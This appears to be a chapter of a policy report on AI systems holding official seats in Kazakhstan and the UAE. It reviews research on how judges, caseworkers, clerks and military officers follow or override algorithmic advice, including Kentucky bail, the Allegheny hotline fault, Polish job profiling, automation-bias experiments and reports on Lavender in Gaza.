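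### Kazakhstan's AI director

Samruk-Kazyna manages Kazakhstan's large state companies and has $96 billion in assets. Its AI system, SKAI, joined the board of directors on 26 September 2025, a day after the removal of a human director, the president's economic assistant. The fund announced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The fund's later list, *Board of Directors*, includes four independent directors, all of them people, and lists SKAI as an ordinary member. Only independent directors can sit on the fund's audit committee, so SKAI's ordinary status excludes it.

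The seat may not be lawful. Replying to an association of minority shareholders, Kazakhstan's financial regulator said that under Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can be a director of such a company, whether or not the state owns it. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility, and that the fund's governance code had no provisions on AI, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026). The association published the reply in January 2026 and also asked the prosecutor general for a legal opinion.

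The fund kept SKAI on the board anyway. Its list of directors cites the law on joint-stock companies as the basis for choosing them. The list includes SKAI and a human director who joined in April 2026, three months after the regulator's reply became public. That reply was a response to a shareholders' association, not a court ruling, so the fund may believe it has an answer to the objection.

SKAI's reported contribution at its first meeting was a set of figures showing that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 percent in a year to 721 billion tenge and would significantly exceed the annual plan, according to Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). A finance officer could have presented the same figures, and the account records no vote. It also compares 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025 to 414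 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. It would be odd to have fewer contracts than producers, so one of those numbers is probably wrong, though the mistake could be the press office's rather than SKAI's.

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalization, said that it writes an opinion on each item and votes on that basis, BAQ.KZ reported. He said that SKAI, like the other directors, had supported practically everything. In that summary, he did not identify any item it voted against or any proposal the board changed because of its opinion.

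The written opinions may matter more than the votes. Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee meetings, in which directors vote without gathering. If they receive SKAI's opinion beforehand, it might be the only analysis they all read apart from management's papers. It has no effect on their votes if they receive it afterwards or don't open it.

SKAI's role has stayed the same since it joined, but the possible effect of its vote has changed several times because the number of human directors has changed.

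| From | Human directors | What SKAI's vote could do |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 6 | Settle a 3–3 tie |
| 20 December 2025 | 7 | Turn a 4–3 decision into a 4–4 tie |
| 25 March 2026 | 6 | Settle a 3–3 tie |
| 24 April 2026 | 7 | Turn a 4–3 decision into a 4–4 tie |

If six human directors all vote, SKAI's full vote has the same effect on results as a vote used only to break ties. If seven vote, SKAI could block a proposal that most of them support, provided that tied proposals fail.

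The effect of SKAI's vote then depends largely on whether the chair, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, has a casting vote in ties. If he does, and there are seven human directors, SKAI's vote can help him but can't hurt him. When he is losing 4–3, SKAI can side with him to make a tie, which he then wins. When he is winning 4–3, he still wins if SKAI sides with his opponents to make a tie. With six human directors, SKAI's vote can only hurt him, because he would win a 3–3 tie without it and SKAI could turn that into a 4–3 defeat. The government elects the board, so it can change the effect of SKAI's vote by adding or removing one director.

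The government is also involved in nearly every other part of the system. SKAI uses a language model that belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, according to BAQ.KZ, and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write SKAI's prompts and that the public would never learn what they were. The prompts may become public eventually, but outsiders can't check whether a director is independent while its instructions are secret.

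The fund's plans for SKAI outside the boardroom have grown quickly. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, described SKAI to the government as a family of AI tools for the whole group, according to Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*. One is a platform for live production and financial data that already covers the national oil, gas and electricity companies. Separate assistants for hiring, purchasing, finance, investment and other work are to merge into a single SKAI assistant. Zhakupov also said that 70 percent of management decisions would involve AI within two years.

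The 70 percent target doesn't measure real authority, because "involve" could mean anything from correcting a memo's grammar to choosing an investment. But the plan does give AI a new way to influence decisions. A manager might use the SKAI assistant to prepare an investment proposal, and the SKAI director might then write an opinion on it and vote for it. Even if the assistant and the director are separate programs, they may share a model and data, and so miss the same mistake. The proposal and the favourable opinion would look to the human directors like two independent judgements.

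The seat's future is now uncertain. On 1 December 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund for bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards, as the government replaced Zhakupov with Zhenis Kassymbek, the former mayor of Astana. Tokayev said that 57 percent of the fund's non-competitive purchasing took place between its own companies, under rules the fund itself writes and enforces (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). He wants a package of reforms within a month.

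The fund had presented SKAI as a way to make its governance more transparent. These complaints, made 14 months later, suggest that SKAI has changed little, though one vote on a board of eight was unlikely to change much. Tokayev also wants the fund to lead in adopting AI, so the reforms might remove SKAI's seat or expand its role.

### The Emirati adviser and the agents

The UAE's National Artificial Intelligence System was to advise the cabinet and federal boards from January 2026, but without a vote. The announcement, published by the Dubai Media Office, leaves open whether ministers must respond to the advice and whether anyone will publish it.

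The role is unusually broad, since a human expert might advise one ministry, but this system is to advise the cabinet and every federal board below it. If it underestimates demand for electricity, the same error could appear in the cabinet's energy policy and in a state company's investment plan. Each body might then take the other's agreement as confirmation. Using different models for different boards would reduce this risk, but the announcement mentions only a single national system.

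The announced start date does not show that the system was used. An adviser could be writing a long analysis of every cabinet paper or answering an occasional question about statistics, and have the same title. A public account of the cabinet meeting in April 2026 names the senior ministers who attended and describes dozens of decisions, from trade talks to the protection of rhinoceroses, but does not mention the advisory member. This is only weak evidence that the system played no part, because such accounts rarely describe who advised whom.

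That April meeting also produced the much larger plan to move half of government to AI agents within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister spoke of models that can run a series of actions without human intervention. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the vice president, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce assigned to carry it out.

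The adviser and the agents need different limits. If the adviser tells ministers that restaurant licence fees are too low, they can ignore the advice, and nothing happens until they act. But an agent in the licensing office might reject a restaurant's application and notify the owner before any official has seen it. That would be a delegated decision, and the rule that the cabinet's adviser has no vote would not protect the owner from it.

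The plan also gives officials a reason to hand over more decisions. During the two years, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how well and how fast they adopt the new systems. A director who requires a person to approve every licence rejection would process fewer applications automatically and could look slow. That depends on what the assessors measure, since they could also consider accuracy or successful appeals. The project has some safeguards on paper, since it is to proceed in phases with continuous assessment of performance and impact.

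The UAE has greatly expanded its plans for using AI, including the 32 AI advisers that the cabinet launched in September 2026, but it has kept the rule that they have no vote. "Half of government" is hard to interpret because the announcement gives no method for counting. A department could qualify by letting an agent book appointments, or by letting it decide who receives housing support. Reaching 50 percent would therefore be a poor measure of how many decisions people had stopped making.

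### Company boards and election candidates

Most of the other AI systems with a title belong to private companies, and Fergana News lists several. In 2014 the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures let a system called VITAL vote on investments. In 2016 the Finnish IT company Tieto put a system called Alicia T. on the leadership team of a new data division. Realbotix, an American company that makes humanoid robots, named one of its robots as an adviser to its board.

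These appointments provide little evidence about AI in government. A private firm mostly risks its owners' money, and owners who dislike the arrangement can sell their shares, but a resident whose clinic closes has no similar way out. The firms also have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their systems do.

The closest match to the UAE's cabinet adviser is Aiden Insight, which became a non-voting observer on the board of Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company in 2024. A year later, the company added a live news feed, a tool that answers questions about the company's finances and a function that analyses its entire portfolio, but Aiden Insight still had no vote. Directors could then use it for far more of their work, though the upgrade alone does not show that they did.

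AI candidates for public office have been symbolic so far. In 2024 the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve", and Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Both lost. If either man had won, he would have held the office himself and could have broken his promise to follow the chatbot at any time.

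### Titles, growth and missing records

A rough way to test how much an AI system's title matters is to ask what would change if the government withdrew it. Diella would probably keep answering questions on e-Albania, so its title seems to far exceed its influence. SKAI's votes probably didn't change the board's decisions in 2025, because the human directors voted the same way. The test doesn't work for the UAE's adviser, because its influence would depend on what ministers do with its analysis, which it could keep sending without a title.

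The sceptics' prediction that AI's role would grow has some support in Kazakhstan and the UAE. Neither government gave the system in the official seat more formal power, but both announced other AI tools and agents for lower-level offices, where most public decisions are made with little scrutiny. A limit on the system in the seat could hold indefinitely while AI's role grew in those offices. In Albania, the promised power over tenders shrank, perhaps because of the legal objections or the criminal case, or because the system was never able to do the work.

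Testing the sceptics' central claim, that officials have stopped checking the advice they get, would require comparing the system's recommendation, the officials' view before they read it and the final decision. Public accounts of the three cases do not provide this information. Cabinets have a legitimate reason to keep their minutes private, since ministers may speak more honestly if their disagreements are not made public.

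A voting total reveals little about the system's authority, because SKAI's agreement with the other directors could have several causes. The directors may have read its opinions and followed them. SKAI may have learned from an archive of board decisions since 2008 to approve proposals, if most of those decisions were approvals. Or staff may have settled every difficulty before the proposals reached the board, so that nobody had a reason to vote no. The vote would be unanimous in all three cases, but SKAI would have a great deal of real authority in the first and almost none in the other two.

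Albania could provide better evidence if Diella ever starts work on tenders. The design that McCarthy Tétrault describes includes an audit trail, and bidding documents are easier to publish than cabinet minutes. If the record included Diella's draft, the expert's corrections and the final text, a losing bidder could see whether a person had changed Diella's requirement for three hospitals.

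## How often officials overrule advice from algorithms

Courts and welfare offices often record both what a system recommended and what the official decided, a record that is missing for the official seats in Albania, Kazakhstan and the UAE. Researchers have used these records to test whether people still make the decisions when a system's role is advisory. The results vary enormously. Judges in Pennsylvania have almost entirely ignored a sentencing tool, while clerks in Polish job centres reportedly changed fewer than one in a hundred of their system's results. Neither finding is enough to show who had real authority.

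### Judges in Virginia, Kentucky and Pennsylvania

In July 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the least risky quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, which would free beds for violent ones. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for factors such as age, employment and past convictions. If the total was below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019).

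Judges could easily ignore the box. They had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the new tool only widened the range of sentences the guidelines allowed. A judge who gave an ordinary jail term instead apparently still complied with the guidelines and did not have to explain why.

Some defendants who avoided jail would have done so without the recommendation, so Stevenson and Doleac measured its effect by comparing defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These defendants posed almost the same risk, but only those on one side received the recommendation. They were 6 percentage points less likely to be sentenced to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

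Judges tended to be more lenient with young defendants than the tool advised. The score counted youth against defendants because young adults reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such patterns as a sign that judges had objectives other than the tool's. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, whereas sceptics of limits would predict that they would use them more.

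Kentucky provides a cleaner test of what a recommendation adds, because judges there already had the algorithm's predictions before they received recommendations. Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail, a court employee would phone a judge, describe the case and report whether the risk of misconduct was low, moderate or high, based on a checklist of 12 questions worth up to 24 points. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges require no money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The checklist stayed the same, so the law should not have changed judges' decisions if advice affects officials only by informing them.

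Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds that judges' bail decisions changed a lot when an algorithm began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The data cover about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 (described in an earlier version, Albright 2024). Before that recommendation, judges released 31 percent of these defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised this by 15 percentage points. Judges still rejected the advice slightly more than half the time, and to do so they only had to say a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

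The size of the effect is less certain for defendants near the cutoff, where a score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cutoff were 13.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Some of that gap came from the labels "moderate" and "high" and from a difference in past felony convictions. Both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 points, so Albright subtracts that earlier gap and attributes the remaining 7.6 points to the recommendation. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they seem not to have done in about a fifth of earlier cases. Correcting for that lowers the effect to 6.2 points, which is still a large change because only 16 percent of defendants just above the cutoff got lenient bail.

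Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges. A judge's mistake is visible when someone she releases commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved. In an interview for McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), Albright said that after the law some of the blame for a bad release could go to the legislature. In Virginia, average sentences fell after the introduction of a separate tool for sex offenders, even though it only authorised longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac, to whom Virginia's judges described a similar imbalance, suspect that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

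In Kentucky, the legislature held some of the authority because it chose the cutoff that turned a score into a recommendation. Recommending leniency for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, but the legislature set the cutoff at 14, which covered 90 percent of cases. A town that asked its AI adviser to recommend closing any service below a certain number of users would be making the same kind of choice, and whoever set that number might influence the clinic's future more than the model did.

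Removing a recommendation may have as large an effect as adding one. Albright cites Hausman's finding that release rates at the American immigration agency, ICE, halved after it removed release recommendations from its software. But the agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in 2020, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges overwhelmingly ignore its recommendations. It also argues that individual judges' distrust of such tools can't explain this. A government that surveyed its ministers about their trust in AI might therefore learn little about how they would use it.

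### A software fault in Allegheny County

Court records rarely show which recommendations were mistakes, but an accident at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, revealed some. Workers there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool scored most reports from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

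For a time, a fault made the software read parts of a family's history as zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

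Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases that their screens marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those marked only because of the fault. The first figure includes the faulty marks, so the rate for correct ones must have been somewhat higher. Workers were therefore more likely to reject a wrong instruction than a right one, although they still followed most of the wrong ones. Some of the wrongly marked families may have deserved a visit for reasons the score didn't measure.

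Workers did better when the score was too low. Of the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The visits suggest these were good decisions. Of the investigated families in that range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others.

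This could reflect skill at spotting mistakes or a habit of not relying on the score. A worker who never looked at the score but read the family's file would produce much the same pattern, because the file still contained the history missing from the score. The tool did have some influence, though. Before its launch, workers investigated 58 percent of the cases it would have rated most serious, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. They still investigated about 45 percent of all cases, so the tool seems to have changed which families got a visit rather than how many.

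De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records. These workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is unknown whether people hired later would do as well. This matters for the sceptics' argument about lost skills because every office eventually replaces its staff.

### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a result

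Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system gave each entry between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights. The interview left little room for unusual circumstances because even the question about the main obstacle to finding work had only 22 preset answers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. The system put 65 percent of people in the second profile and 33 percent in the third, which offered the least chance of assistance.

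In the Polish government's evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. If clerks really changed fewer than 1 percent of the results, satisfaction with the system was not the reason, and automation bias is also a poor explanation.

The purpose of the reform may explain more. Critics had complained that clerks used their discretion differently from region to region and favoured people who were easy to place in work. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the government's supporters presented the algorithm as a way to make assessments uniform across the country. A clerk who often overrode it would have brought back the discretion it was meant to remove. *How Context Matters*, a study of how caseworkers oversaw the Polish system, criticises earlier research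 for focusing on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, office organisation, professional norms and the technology itself also shape what caseworkers do.

The low override rate might even exaggerate the system's control. Clerks conducted the interview, so a clerk who wanted a different profile for someone could in principle have picked a different answer from the 22. The database would then have recorded the clerk as agreeing with the system. There is no evidence of how common this was, but a count of overrides would not include it.

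### How to read an override rate

An override rate measured at a single point in time is as hard to interpret as a falling one. Suppose an AI adviser sends a ministry 1,000 recommendations, and 20 of them are wrong. Three officials might handle them as follows.

| Official | Rejects sound advice | Rejects mistaken advice | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
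| Checks each case | 2% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Rejects a third at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The official who checks each case catches 16 of the 20 mistakes, yet she overrules the algorithm about as often overall as the colleague who reads nothing. The third official catches about seven mistakes and rejects more than 320 sound recommendations, although he looks the most independent. The careful official differs from the other two in the gap between the table's middle columns.

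Planting mistakes is one way to measure that gap. The fault in Allegheny's system did this by accident, and the result, a little over nine percentage points, was better than chance but far from reliable checking. Doing it deliberately in live abuse cases would be unethical, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. Using old or invented cases avoids the harm, but people may check more or less carefully when no child is at risk. Even a good result applies only to the kind of mistake that someone thought to plant, since a clerk who notices a missing criminal record might not notice that the system undervalues a grandmother's help.

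Planted mistakes also don't show how much the advice changes decisions. Measuring that requires withholding the advice from some cases at random and recording what the system would have recommended. Suppose ministers approve 70 percent of the projects that an AI adviser favours when they can read its advice, and 62 percent of such projects when they can't. The advice is then responsible for only eight approvals per hundred favoured projects. If ministers would have approved only 20 percent without the advice, it would be responsible for 50 per hundred, but the override rate would be 30 percent in both cases.

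A cutoff can partly substitute for randomisation when nobody is willing to randomise. In Virginia and Kentucky, the people just above the cutoff served as a comparison group that happened not to receive the recommendation. This method measures influence only near the cutoff, where cases are close and advice may matter more than usual. In Kentucky, Albright also found increases of 10 to 20 percentage points for every score from 0 to 13, so the effect there was not confined to borderline cases.

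Influence alone isn't evidence of careless deference, so an evaluation of an AI cabinet adviser would need to measure both how often its advice changed decisions and how often ministers caught mistakes planted in it. If the advice changed many decisions and ministers still caught most of the mistakes, they would be using it well, but if they caught hardly any, they would have handed much of the decision-making to the system.

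### Following the advice that suits

Two experiments tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, the habit of following advice that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

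American judges also appear to respond to risk scores differently by race in real cases. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score to set cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson told the outlet that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. In Virginia, judges were more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

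In Kentucky, Albright finds that the racial gap came mainly from differences between judges, so prejudice in individual judges may not be the whole explanation. Judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation of lenient bail, perhaps because they expected it to give them less political cover. A Black defendant could therefore have a lower chance of lenient bail because of where he was arrested, even if the local judge treated all defendants alike. Allegheny's hotline workers showed no such racial gap. After the tool's launch, they investigated a larger share of the highest-risk cases for both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children.

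Earlier sentencing tools had the same problem. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained arithmetic errors. According to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly light and to discount those that were mistakenly severe. A test that planted only severe errors would therefore have made the judges look more vigilant than they were.

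Officials who follow algorithmic advice selectively keep more authority than a high rate of agreement suggests, because they choose when to agree. That is not always good. The Virginia judges who spared young offenders were applying an old legal principle, but a judge who believes a risk score only when the defendant is Black is using it to make prejudice look objective. On the four-member council, a member who already wants lower taxes could cite the AI system's analysis whenever it favours closing the clinic and call it unreliable when it doesn't, so its recommendations would appear in the minutes of every meeting but never change her vote.

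### What goes with deference and resistance

The effort it takes to disagree seems an obvious influence, and the American cases line up with it.

| Setting | Advice not followed | What it took to reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing | More than half | Apparently no explanation |
| Kentucky bail | About half | A few words by phone |
| Allegheny hotline, mandatory cases | 34% | A supervisor's approval |

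But these three cases differ in too many other ways to establish the effect. A hotline worker who drops a case may leave a child in danger, so she has a reason to follow a warning even without a supervisor. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone takes a risk that she could avoid by refusing. Officials may be more willing to follow advice when it recommends the choice that nobody will blame them for, and this may matter as much as the paperwork.

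The effect of workload is hard to judge. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, much of it on pilots, finds that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance on automated advice. Yet Kentucky's judges decided bail in a few minutes and still rejected the recommendation in about half of cases. People in a hurry do whatever is easiest. A new clerk may find it easiest to accept the algorithm's advice, while a judge who has set bail thousands of times may follow her own routine. An overworked minister would probably defer on an unfamiliar subject, such as the design of a fishing quota, and follow her habits on one that she has argued about for years.

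Having to answer for a decision can make officials either more or less likely to defer to an algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, and suggest that this matters for elected officials and others whom the public watches. Albright's results suggest that fear of blame makes following a recommendation more attractive. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on what the official has to answer for. An official who must explain how she reached her decision has a reason to study the case, while one who expects criticism only if things go wrong has a reason to follow the advice. Requiring ministers to give reasons only when they reject an AI system's advice would encourage them to follow it to avoid blame.

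Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people from the United States Military Academy were less prone to it than the general public and had better calibrated views of AI. The study describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It also found that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Teaching ministers to distrust an AI adviser could therefore lead them to discard good advice without making them any better at recognising bad advice.

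Whether people overrule an algorithm also depends on the type of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, such as identifying a fault in an aircraft, where a person could in principle find the correct answer. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve predictions about people, some of which are bound to be wrong. Someone who sees those errors may give up on the tool even if it is more accurate than they are. An AI adviser to a cabinet would do both kinds of work. Ministers might accept its summary of a 200-page contract too readily, because summarising looks like a task with a right answer, and then dismiss a sound forecast of unemployment because the last one was wrong.

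### From scores to written arguments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tools that produced a number, a label or a ticked box. Tuite (2026), in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, describes public employment services as increasingly moving towards language models. Where the Polish tool assigned a job profile, a language model could write a page explaining why someone should retrain as an electrician.

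The finding most likely to carry over to AI advisers is that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. Kentucky's recommendation did so by shifting blame away from officials, and written advice can shift blame just as well if its source has enough standing. A minister who followed the cabinet's official AI adviser would be better protected from blame than one who had asked a chatbot on her phone, even if both ran on the same model. Giving an AI an official seat could therefore make its advice more influential without improving it, which is a difficulty for those who favour such seats for their openness.

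Allegheny's encouraging result is much less secure. Workers there received only a score and had to look elsewhere for the facts. A language model can also supply the facts, by summarising the call and the family's records. If it omits an arrest from both the summary and its assessment, the worker sees nothing that conflicts with the advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that, with their own tool, displaying the information behind the score might have helped workers notice the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the original records.

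Fluent reasons could make the problem worse. In a study of Facebook's News Feed, explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not whether its output was correct. But a written argument gives a knowledgeable official more to challenge than a score does. If the advice is to close a clinic because few patients use it in the evening, a councillor who has seen its car park full at that time can reject the conclusion and explain why. If she saw only a score of 14 out of 20 for closure, she might not know that evening use was the issue. Written reasons are probably useful to officials who know the subject and most persuasive to those who don't.

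An override is also harder to define when the advice is written in prose. A hotline worker either investigates a family or doesn't. But if an AI adviser recommends closing a clinic and the council closes it only on Fridays, the council has rejected the conclusion but may have accepted everything the system wrote about costs. The council could also close the clinic entirely for a reason that appears nowhere in the analysis. A clerk would record an override in the first case and agreement in the second, although the system had more influence in the first. Randomly withholding the advice would still make it possible to measure its influence, because this requires comparing only the final decisions. But a hotline takes thousands of calls, while a cabinet may decide on a new port once in a generation, so there might never be enough cases to compare for the largest decisions.

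## Whether limits hold when decisions are consequential

One prediction is that officials check an AI system's advice more carefully on a war or a gas pipeline safety rule than on library opening hours, because a mistake would harm them more and the government might not recover from it. The limit on the system's role would then tighten when people most needed it. The opposite prediction is that officials rely on the system more when the stakes are high, because they often make such decisions in a crisis. A deadline, unfamiliar technical detail and a rival who may act first can all make checking harder.

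Each prediction may be right for some decisions. The four councillors can spend months on their clinic, while an officer choosing a target may have seconds. Experiments can vary the stakes and the time available separately, whereas in real crises the two usually change together.

### Experiments on stakes and time pressure

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone, then the same pictures with AI recommendations, 12 of which were wrong. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if they made too many mistakes.

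The people with more at stake spent longer on each picture, which matches the first prediction, but they were no more accurate and followed more of the wrong recommendations. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. Johnson's estimates suggest that extra time neither helped nor hurt the high-stakes group in this respect. Extra time multiplied the odds of keeping a correct answer by 3.09 at low stakes, and high stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32, which gives 0.99. This is a milder result than Johnson describes when he says the high-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

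The stakes for these participants were a £4.50 bonus, far lower than in a cabinet decision, and they could consult only the picture and a short tutorial. A minister who spends another week deciding about a port can call an engineer. Extra time may therefore help only when people can use it to get new information.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found a similar pattern. People who could lose money spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the AI's advice, yet overall they used the advice less well and were less accurate. Participants under time pressure relied on the AI more, but became worse at both accepting its good advice and rejecting its bad advice.

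Time pressure had a smaller effect in a pathology task. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants' reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. Their confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. If officials react the same way, asking them about their confidence would not reveal that they were relying more on the AI.

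Some evidence suggests that stakes make people more cautious. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice raised people's confidence by about 46 points when nothing was at stake and by about 36 points when something was. But stakes did not detectably change the advice's effect on people's accuracy or their willingness to withhold judgement.

One remedy for overreliance is to show people the AI's advice only after they have answered for themselves. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier evidence that this works, but notes that it also slows people down. An air-defence crew would not have time for the delay, though a council easily would.

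These results support only half of the first prediction, because people with more to lose tried harder but did not catch more mistakes. They also don't cover the stakes that officials face personally, such as the upcoming elections that seem to have made bail judges defer more to an algorithm.

### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known claim that human checks failed in war concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. At one point as many as 37,000 people were reportedly on its list.

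Intelligence officers said they knew the system was only 90 percent accurate but spent seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. One said he would "invest 20 seconds for each target", according to The Conversation. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take one officer more than 18 years of full-time work. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people on it were not militants, and confirming that a target was male would not have saved the civilian men among them.

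The army denies that the software worked this way. It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The officers who described the 20-second checks are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

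The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination of every name while officers with a long list spend only 20 seconds on each. Logs of how long each review took and how many names the officers rejected could settle much of the dispute, but they are not public.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that any hurried review probably came from a mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce many targets. That pressure matters for deciding who held real authority. If commanders knew the error rate and still demanded more targets than officers could examine, they still controlled the policy even though the officers no longer controlled individual decisions. The commanders would have chosen to accept the mistakes, much as Kentucky's legislature chose the cutoff for lenient bail.

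### What American policy asks of commanders

Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and how to use the weapon. A captain could meet the standard by setting a ship's defences to fire automatically at incoming missiles.

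Under the directive, much of the scrutiny happens before a crisis. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, when they have time to ask for tests. However, the deputy defence secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need, so pressure from rivals can weaken this limit too.

A breach would be hard to prove, because "appropriate" has no fixed minimum. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Software that only suggests names to an officer would fall outside that definition, even if the officer approved every name. Other military rules and the laws of war would still apply to the strike.

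### A supplier's limits on the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a private vendor dictate how it used a tool it had bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A contract worth up to $200 million was at risk.

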